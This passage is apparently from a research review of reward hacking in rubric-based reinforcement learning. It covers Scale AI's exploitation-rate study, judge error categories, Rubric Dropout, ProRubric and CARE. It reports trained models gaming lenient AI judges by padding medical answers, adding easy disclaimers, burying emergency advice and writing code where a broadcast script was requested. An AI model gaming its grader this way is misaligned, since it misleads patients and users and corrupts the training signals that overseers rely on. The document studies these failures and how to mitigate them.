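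A bias toward polish also cannot explain the low scores of the emptiest answers. In another example from Yoon and colleagues, a user asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model defined all four but left out the markers. After checker-only training, the model wrote the four terms with a "!?!?" before each and defined none of them. CALIF's version has both the markers and the definitions, so the requested format did not prevent a model from defining the terms.

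## Scale AI's rubric experiments: credit for criteria that were not met

A code-based checker can count the words in a medical answer but can't tell whether the answer names the right warning signs, so developers often have an AI judge mark the answer against a rubric. If the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, training reinforces an answer that lacks the required content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how often this happened in training runs at the AI data company Scale AI.

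### One rubric, two sets of marks

The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question has its own rubric, taken from the roughly 110,000 that language models wrote for *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The reward is the weight of the criteria that a judge model marks as met, divided by the total weight. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same.

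Every 25 training steps, a panel of three other judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the model's answers to 300 test questions in each field. These marks were not used in training. The training judge marked the same answers against the same criteria, and both sets of marks were combined into scores using the same weighted sum. Any gap between the two scores must therefore come from the judges' verdicts, not from a missing criterion, a badly chosen weight or compensation.

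### How many new credits were unearned

When the reward rises during training, the answers may have improved, or the training judge may be making more mistakes in the model's favour. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues look at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. They define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

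Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three panel judges reject the 5-point criterion, and two reject the 3-point one. The measure is cautious, so the 3-point criterion doesn't count as an error because one panel judge accepted it. The rate is therefore 5/10, or 50%.

In the table, the third and fourth columns compare each training judge with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model.

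| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel | Criteria credited against the panel's vote | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

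By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. In medicine, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. Larger models had the same problem. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the same weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

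The rate can rise without the judge making more errors. If 39 unearned credits accompany 61 earned ones, and the earned ones then fall to 21, the rate goes from 39% to 65% with the same number of errors. Some of the rise may have happened this way, since genuine improvement slowed. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of errors also grew.

Results on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, also support the finding, using different criteria and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. According to the paper, the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in its table imply 19%.

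### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. They compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, and measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, close to the level of agreement between human experts on similar tasks.

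GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so this comparison gives no reason to trust a panel member over the strong training judge. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been reasonable, so the true error rate there could be lower than 15% to 28%.

Strong judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In Peng and colleagues' study of research reports and coding sessions, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview passed an answer that broke a rule to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a required safeguard, because the answer didn't explicitly call the safeguard necessary.

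A deletion test adds to the panel's evidence against the weak judge. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 delete everything in an answer that met a particular criterion, then had the judge mark the answer again. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did, assuming that GPT-5.5 removed all the required content.

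In one of Scale AI's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add a known flaw to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so they don't have to decide which judge is right. One judge scores the answer, and another adds 0.5 if the answer contains a feature that deserves no credit, such as self-praise. In six of eight such experiments with Qwen3-4B, the combined reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

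The added flaw also reduced compliance with hard requirements. The model scored 31.7 on IFBench before training on instruction-following tasks, 33.3 after training without any bonus, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Which unmet criteria earn credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and described the mistake in a sentence that left out the subject matter. A smaller model then assigned the mistake to a category.

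The table illustrates the categories with a question about the ages at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The criteria paraphrase a RubricHub rubric that appears in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the answers are hypothetical.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the required parts is missing | 32.9% | Less common after age 5 and very rare after 7 | Mentions only age 5 |
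| Only the general topic matches | 21.1% | Links the risk to loose ligaments and bone development | Says that young children are still growing |
| The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% | States that it is most common from ages 1 to 4 | Says that toddlers often get it |
| A reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Cases fall after age 5 because ligaments and bones develop | Says that cases fall, but not why |
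| A related idea replaces the required one | about 8% | Identifies the injury as a partial dislocation | Calls it a sprain |
| The answer has too few items | about 3% | Lists at least three anatomical factors | Lists two |

The prompt told every judge to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, so a lenient instruction doesn't explain the most common mistake. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made each kind in similar proportions.

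The simplest remedy is to write a separate criterion for each part. For example, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends splitting in two a criterion that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. Li and colleagues' principles also include one requirement per criterion, but the nursemaid's elbow rubric shows that the models didn't always follow that principle.

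But splitting gives some of the points to an answer that meets only one part, even if that part is useless on its own.

Fan and Yoon keep each criterion whole and have the judge score it on three questions: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three scores becomes the criterion's score. Their method also rewrites vague criteria during training, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". In their experiments, removing the evidence checks lowered final results by 1.2 points on a hard subset of HealthBench and 2.6 on a dental imaging test.

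Checking criteria with code could have prevented only a few of these errors, because most of the criteria concern content. In a sample of 500 prompts, facts that the answer had to include made up 70.6% of the rubric weight. A text search could check perhaps three or four of the 16 criteria for nursemaid's elbow, such as one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". RubricHub's own training method uses rules to check criteria of this kind, but Mahmoud and colleagues had the AI judge grade every criterion.

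Code can check more of the criteria in other fields. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Huawei on questions about images, where code could check about 61% of the criteria. A language model extracted a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compared the two. With this comparison, undeserved credit fell from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers designed to trick the grader, and from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that never stated a final choice.

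### When the checklist prefers the worse answer

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. A panel of three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

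The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly reward adding content. Criteria that require something to be present carry 90.2% of the weight, and those that require accuracy or the absence of something carry 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

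The rubrics contain so few penalties partly because the graders are weak. When Li and colleagues added criteria that deducted points for faults, their trained model scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them. They attribute the lower score to the grader's poor accuracy on such criteria, and left them out.

On IF-RewardBench, a checklist usually helped judges to find faults. In this experiment, the overall comparison revealed losses in accuracy and conciseness that the checklist missed. But the prompt for that comparison instructed judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. With a more neutral prompt, fewer than 78.4% of the verdicts might have gone to the original model.

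The factual correctness score is based on the number of errors, so the lower score also doesn't mean that a larger share of the claims was wrong. One or two minor errors correspond to a 5, and three or four to a 3. An answer nearly three times as long with the same error rate would therefore score lower. In the paper's analysis, the share of incorrect claims hardly changed as answers met more of the rubric, but the number of incorrect claims rose, so a patient reading the longer answer would still encounter more false statements.

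The losses were much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. This weighting can't explain the smaller drop in the overall rating, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics and the judges who gave the rating saw no rubric. A more likely reason is that answers to these questions grew only 1.7 times longer.

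The same pattern appeared in other fields and with other judges. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. The stronger judge reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then compute how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

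gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, the model becomes nearly as likely to write such answers without the rubric as with it. These answers are a useful target because they meet far more of the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in the model's prompt, while the weak-judge run never got above 0.38 without the rubric.

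In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until or nearly until the end.

Using the gap to decide when to stop training would have helped only modestly in these runs. For the three model sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap would be more useful in a run where quality peaked and then collapsed.

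The gap also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because the rubric shapes the target answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Rubric Dropout

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues, also mainly at Scale AI, proposed Rubric Dropout, a way to limit the damage from a weak judge. With a fixed rubric, the same shortcut can earn credit at every training step. For example, a tidy bulleted summary may be marked "well-organized" on every question, whatever it contains. Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each step, so a shortcut earns credit only when its criterion remains. At least three criteria are kept each time, and all the answers in a GRPO group are graded on the same ones so that their rewards stay comparable.

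The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on questions from other tests. The table shows Claude's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
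| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout, and the late averages were 26.2 and 23.1. The table reports the higher result, and the lower one is no better than the score without dropout. The 3-point difference between these identical set-ups is larger than the 2-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter medical model. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

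Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. GPT-4o-mini credited, and Claude rejected, 29.5% of all criteria with dropout and 37.3% without it. Stopping training at the best checkpoint would have helped more, since that checkpoint scored 67.5 without dropout, compared with a late average of 57.4 with it.

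Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because the model can still earn credit from one copy when another is dropped. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. They report improvements of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest improvement was for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but it was measured against the weaker of two ordinary-dropout runs, which scored 23.1. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, by 26.2 to 25.1.

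Dropout also can't correct badly chosen weights. In the delivery-message rubric, the word limit is worth 3 points, and a greeting, an apology and thanks are worth 2 each. Dropout must keep at least three of these four criteria, so it can remove only one at a time. The long message still scores higher than the short one, by 4 points to 3 if dropout removes a courtesy and by 6 to 0 if it removes the word limit.

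## Clinical advice: when easy criteria make up for a missed critical one

In a medical rubric, easy criteria may together outweigh the advice to go to hospital, just as a greeting, an apology and thanks together outweigh the word limit in the delivery-message rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this problem in models trained to answer health questions and proposes ProRubric, which groups criteria so that they earn credit only together.

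### What one criterion is worth

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ positive wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Criteria that describe a fault have negative weights, and the result is limited to the range 0 to 1.

In one training question, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as common earns 7. An answer that does both of these but lists no warning signs therefore scores 5 points more than an answer that lists only the warning signs.

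During training, what matters is how much the model can gain by meeting a criterion more often. If pᵢ is the probability of meeting criterion i, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

expected reward = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A gain of ten percentage points on one criterion adds as much to the reward as the same gain on any other criterion with equal weight, however hard each is to achieve. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to a correct triage decision (how urgently the person needs care) and a reminder to drink enough water. The model can already write the reminder and only has to include it every time, while triage takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong. The researchers present this as an argument about what the reward favours, and don't claim to prove that GRPO will improve performance on the easy criteria first.

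The judge can give easy criteria even more influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, the difference between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. If a judge credits the water reminder in 95% of answers that contain it and 5% of those that don't, the gain is 0.9. If it credits the triage decision in 80% of correct cases and 40% of wrong ones, the gain is 0.4, so the reminder has more than twice the influence at the same weight. Equalising the gains doesn't reliably fix this. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria that the judge scored less reliably.

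Rubric writers may intend a stricter rule than a weighted sum. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reserve the label "Essential" for facts and safety checks whose omission "invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, however, a response that omits one loses only that criterion's weight.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical questions, using ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. They then scored the model on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness, using criteria that were not part of the training. Coverage uses the benchmark's specific criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses 34 separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

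The main evaluation judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team also used GPT-5.6-luna and Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge.

| Evaluation judge | Coverage, before → after training | Appropriateness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | – | 33.7 → 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |

Appropriateness scores from all three judges fell, though Doubao-lite's fell much less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). Appropriateness fell even more for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs with regular checkpoints, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

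The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. In one of them, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever" and received a 10,890-character answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded that answer as failing both of the physician criteria that applied. One requires a referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the model to ask for missing information or explain what to do in the likely scenarios.

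The 911 answer would meet a criterion that only requires it to recommend calling 911, so it has no lost credit to make up for and isn't strictly a case of compensation. The problem is that the answer can earn points for the 350 words before that recommendation without losing any for the delay.

Some of the fall in appropriateness may also come from violations that the judge missed during training. Every run with a rubric reward used Doubao-mini as the training judge, although the team compared several judges for evaluation. After training, Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about 45% of the physician criteria, up from 27.5% before. If Doubao-mini is as lenient as Doubao-lite, the training reward included credit that a stricter judge would have withheld.

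### Testing the reward before training

The researchers tested the scoring rule more directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale for the weighted sum and three alternatives. "Grouped" criteria keep their wording but earn credit only if all those in the group are met. For the holistic score, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one mark from 1 to 10.

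| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

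If the two effects simply add up, an answer that lost its key advice but gained a bare mention of a relevant item would score about 6 points higher under the weighted sum. Mentioning the item clearly raises the reward, since a paraphrase changes it by only about 1 point.

The loss of 0.9 for deleting the key advice is harder to interpret. In the car-accident rubric, the warning signs are worth 10/233, or 4.3 points on this scale, so one would expect deleting something important to lower the score by more. The same advice might appear elsewhere in the answer, or the answer might never have earned the credit. The judge may also have missed the deletion, as GPT-4o-mini usually did in Fan and Yoon's test.

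Grouping barely changes this figure, and even under ProRubric the deletion lowers the score by only 2.2 points. The alternatives mainly reduce the reward for easy additions and do much less to increase the penalty for leaving out the critical advice.

### How ProRubric groups the criteria

ProRubric divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i, which for a fault means avoiding it. Group k then has

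group score = product of qᵢ over the criteria in the group

group weight = sum of |wᵢ| over the same criteria

reward = Σ (group weight × group score) / Σ group weights

Because the group score is a product, a single 0 makes the whole group worth nothing. The 32 car-accident criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | Some of the ways to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, or omits advice on not eating or drinking |
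| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, or doesn't explain how pain in one area can come from another |
| Expected tests | 36 | Omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without repeating the main safety message |

The value of meeting a criterion now depends on the rest of its group. If the criteria are independent, a small increase in pᵢ raises the expected reward by that increase multiplied by the group's share of the weight and by the probability that the group's other criteria are all met. The emergency group has 59/233 of the weight, or 25.3%. Suppose it contained three criteria, and the model became 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. That would add 2.5 points to the expected reward if the other two were always met, but only 0.6 if each were met half the time. This also helps to explain why deleting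 the key advice lowers the reward so little, since an answer that already fails the group for another reason gets no credit for the group even with the advice included.

In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and no product is computed. The paragraph ends in a failure clause, which names conditions that void the group whatever else the answer contains. The training judge reads the paragraph and returns one verdict. This relies on the judge to enforce every part of a compound requirement, but in Scale AI's experiments the most common mistake was to credit such a requirement when one part was missing.

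The failure clauses can also be too strict. An answer that tells the user to go straight to an emergency department but doesn't advise against eating or drinking gets no credit for recognising the emergency.

Passing some groups can still make up for failing another. Suppose one answer fails to recommend urgent care but satisfies the other three groups. It scores 174/233, or 0.75. A second answer recommends urgent care and covers everything else except how pain in one area can come from another. That omission makes it fail the whole group for possible causes, so it scores 115/233, or 0.49. ProRubric would reinforce the first answer over the second.

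*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead builds a graph of how the criteria for a question depend on one another. Credit for one criterion can then depend on whether the answer meets that criterion's prerequisites. However, a person or model has to identify these dependencies for each rubric, while ProRubric needs only the groups of criteria.

### Which changes helped

The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs per reward.

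| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
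| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. All three runs with grouping scored higher than all three with the weighted sum, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

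Shortening the answers hardly helped. At 6,800 characters they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of length. But ProRubric's answers were even longer and scored almost 10 points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

A penalty for drifting from the untrained model had a larger effect. At its strongest setting, it raised appropriateness under the weighted sum to 49.3 but left coverage at 28.4, not far above where it started. ProRubric with a weaker penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, so it kept more of the gain in coverage at similar appropriateness.

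For the reweighting test, the researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave criteria for needless tests a small negative weight. If all criteria had started with equal weights, this would have raised the critical ones' share of the positive weight from 13.5% to about 38%. Three ordinary criteria would still make up for one missed critical one, and the team didn't test weights extreme enough to prevent ordinary criteria from ever doing so.

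The results also don't show that strict gates are the best rule. A single holistic score did as well as ProRubric with the 4B model and slightly better with the 8B one (47.6 against 45.8). Allowing partial credit within each group also made little difference. The researchers acknowledge this and say the successful versions are alike in that none scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

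In the strictest version, which put everything into a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups, so the model learned nothing from them. This may be why that version had lower coverage.

All-or-nothing rewards have worked better than partial credit for training models to follow instructions. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards based on rubrics. A model trained with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise scored 58.1. Rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mix of the two gave 55.7. *AdvancedIF* suggests that the strict reward may do best because instruction-following tests also count complete success. With a medical rubric of 30 criteria, however, a good answer may reasonably leave several unmet.

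### The disagreement with Scale AI

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the similar decline in their own medical model to incomplete rubrics, which contain few penalties for errors, padding or irrelevance. The ProRubric team argues that the scoring formula is responsible, because changing it while keeping the same criteria improved the results.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the Scale AI evidence is correlational, and they suggest reweighting the criteria or adding penalties as a next step. The ProRubric study tried reweighting, which failed, but it didn't add a penalty for burying the main advice.

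Another experiment in the same study came closer, in which the team added one fixed criterion to every rubric. It required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave it the average weight of a ProRubric group, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the rubric's new total weight.

| Scoring rule | Appropriateness, original rubric | With the added criterion |
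|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. This supports Scale AI's explanation more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The researchers leave the criterion out of ProRubric because it resembles what the physician criteria measure, which is a fair reason not to count it as part of their method. But the result still shows that filling a gap in the rubric can help without changing the formula.

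The criterion was also imprecise. The training judge marked it unmet in 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. That figure rose to 81.7% when the team added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence. The criterion therefore seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extra material.

The holistic score's success doesn't settle the dispute either. In the experiment with edited answers, a needless high-risk test lowered the holistic score by 4.5 points, although the researchers say no criterion forbade it. The judge seems to have applied standards outside the listed criteria, which would partly fill the gaps that Scale AI describes. ProRubric's failure clauses also add new conditions. Grouping the criteria in their original wording is the cleanest test of the formula alone, and it accounts for about a third of the loss.

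*Eat Your Precision* (2026) provides further evidence that missing penalties contribute to the problem. With a standard reward for coverage, the share of criteria met rose by 15.0 percentage points where something had to be present, but fell by 3.2 points where something had to be absent. A reward that also accounted for precision, penalising unnecessary content, nearly matched the first gain and raised the share met in the second group by 5.7 points.

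The two explanations are compatible. A weighted sum rewards each easy addition, and an incomplete rubric does not penalize the harm those additions do. Using both ProRubric and the extra criterion recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points, more than either did alone, but left the model well below its starting point.

### Where ProRubric falls short

Without the extra criterion or a drift penalty, ProRubric's best appropriateness score is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the specific criteria. Judges that saw no rubric disagreed about which model was better overall. In medical comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 33% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 80% of the time.

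A simpler method did much better on appropriateness. The team trained the same model to imitate answers from the RubricHub dataset, each chosen from six candidates for having the highest rubric score. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, and its coverage matched ProRubric's. However, its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric kept it at 65.1%. Rubric scores can therefore be useful for choosing training examples even when they are harmful as a reward.

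The weighted sum didn't harm every subject. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and whether it avoids repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained 4B model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

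The rise in writing remains unexplained. Adding correct but unrequested content to the untrained model's answers raised their reward by 18.9 points in writing, not much less than the 22.7 in medicine, so the explanation can't be that the writing rubrics give no credit for added material. Simply naming an item raised the reward by only 1.3 points in writing, compared with 7.3 in medicine.

Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, and they often require a derivation that a model can't fake by mentioning a term. Grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points in science, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered as well as the formula.

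The judges also disagreed sharply about whether training on science had done any harm. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 1.2% of comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but more repetitive. Even among the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed its own separate redundancy check. It evidently gave completeness more weight relative to the extra length than GPT-5.6-luna did. The study had no human readers, so it can't show which judge was closer to what a user would want.

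### Withholding the whole reward

ProRubric withholds credit for one group at a time, while other methods withhold the entire reward when an answer fails a critical criterion, much like the gates built on code checkers. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, sets the reward to zero if the model fails any safety-critical criterion. Models routinely meet 10 of 11 criteria on a task and score 0 because the one they failed was safety-critical. Many of these criteria concern whether the model placed a medical order, which a program can check in the log.

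Yu and colleagues use a gate in their work on questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is

reward = content gate × format gate × Σ wₖsₖ

where sₖ is the score for criterion k, adjusted within the group of answers. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages. Additional criteria can therefore improve an answer's reward but can't rescue an answer that fails an essential one.

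Because of the adjustment, whether an answer passes the gate depends partly on the other answers' scores. Suppose the pass threshold is 0.5 and three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on an essential criterion. The method rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, so the 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4. That answer fails the gate even though its original score was above the threshold.

Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-VL model on each of three datasets and compared their method with a reward for the final answer alone. Their method raised the average over 15 visual tests from 76.4 to 77.7 on one dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 on another and from 77.4 to 78.2 on the third. These gains can't be attributed to the gate, because the method also adds criteria for intermediate steps, uses code for some of them and adjusts the scores, and the team didn't train a version with everything except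 the gate.

In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did test their version separately. During training, an AI judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the model's answer exploits a loophole in the rubric, the judge can rewrite the criterion or add a rule against the exploit. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script". The model wrote Python code, so the judge added a rule that the script must be for a broadcast.

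Breaking any such rule triggers a veto:

reward = share of all criteria met × product of the scores for the added rules

Each added rule scores 1 or 0. If a rubric has ten ordinary criteria and one added rule, an answer that meets everything except the rule gets 10/11, or 0.91, with a plain average and 0 with the veto.

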